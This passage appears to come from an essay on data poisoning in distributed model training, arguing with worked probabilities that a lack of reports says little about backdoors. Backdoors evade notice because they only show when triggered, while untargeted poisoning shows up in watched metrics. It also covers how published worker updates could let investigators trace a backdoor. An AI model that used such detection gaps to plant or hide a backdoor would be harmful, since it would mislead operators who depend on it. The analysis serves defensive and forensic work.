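The more likely an attack is to be reported, the more a lack of reports should reassure an operator. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone has poisoned a particular platform. If 90% of such attacks become known, hearing of none lowers that chance to 2.4%. If only 5% become known, the chance falls only to 19.2%. Untargeted poisoning is closer to the 90% case because it damages the metrics that operators watch, while a backdoor is closer to the 5% case because it is usually discovered only if someone happens to use the feature that triggers it, recognises the result as more than an ordinary mistake, and reports it.

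Surveys of practitioners have the same weakness, since people can only report attacks they have noticed. Companies may also keep quiet about attacks they find, to protect their reputation or to avoid telling attackers which methods work. Tracing a backdoor to a worker requires the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides and many operators have no reason to keep. Gauntlet's workers, however, publish their updates in cloud storage with reliable timestamps. If the operators preserve those files, an investigator who found a backdoor years later could still search for its source.
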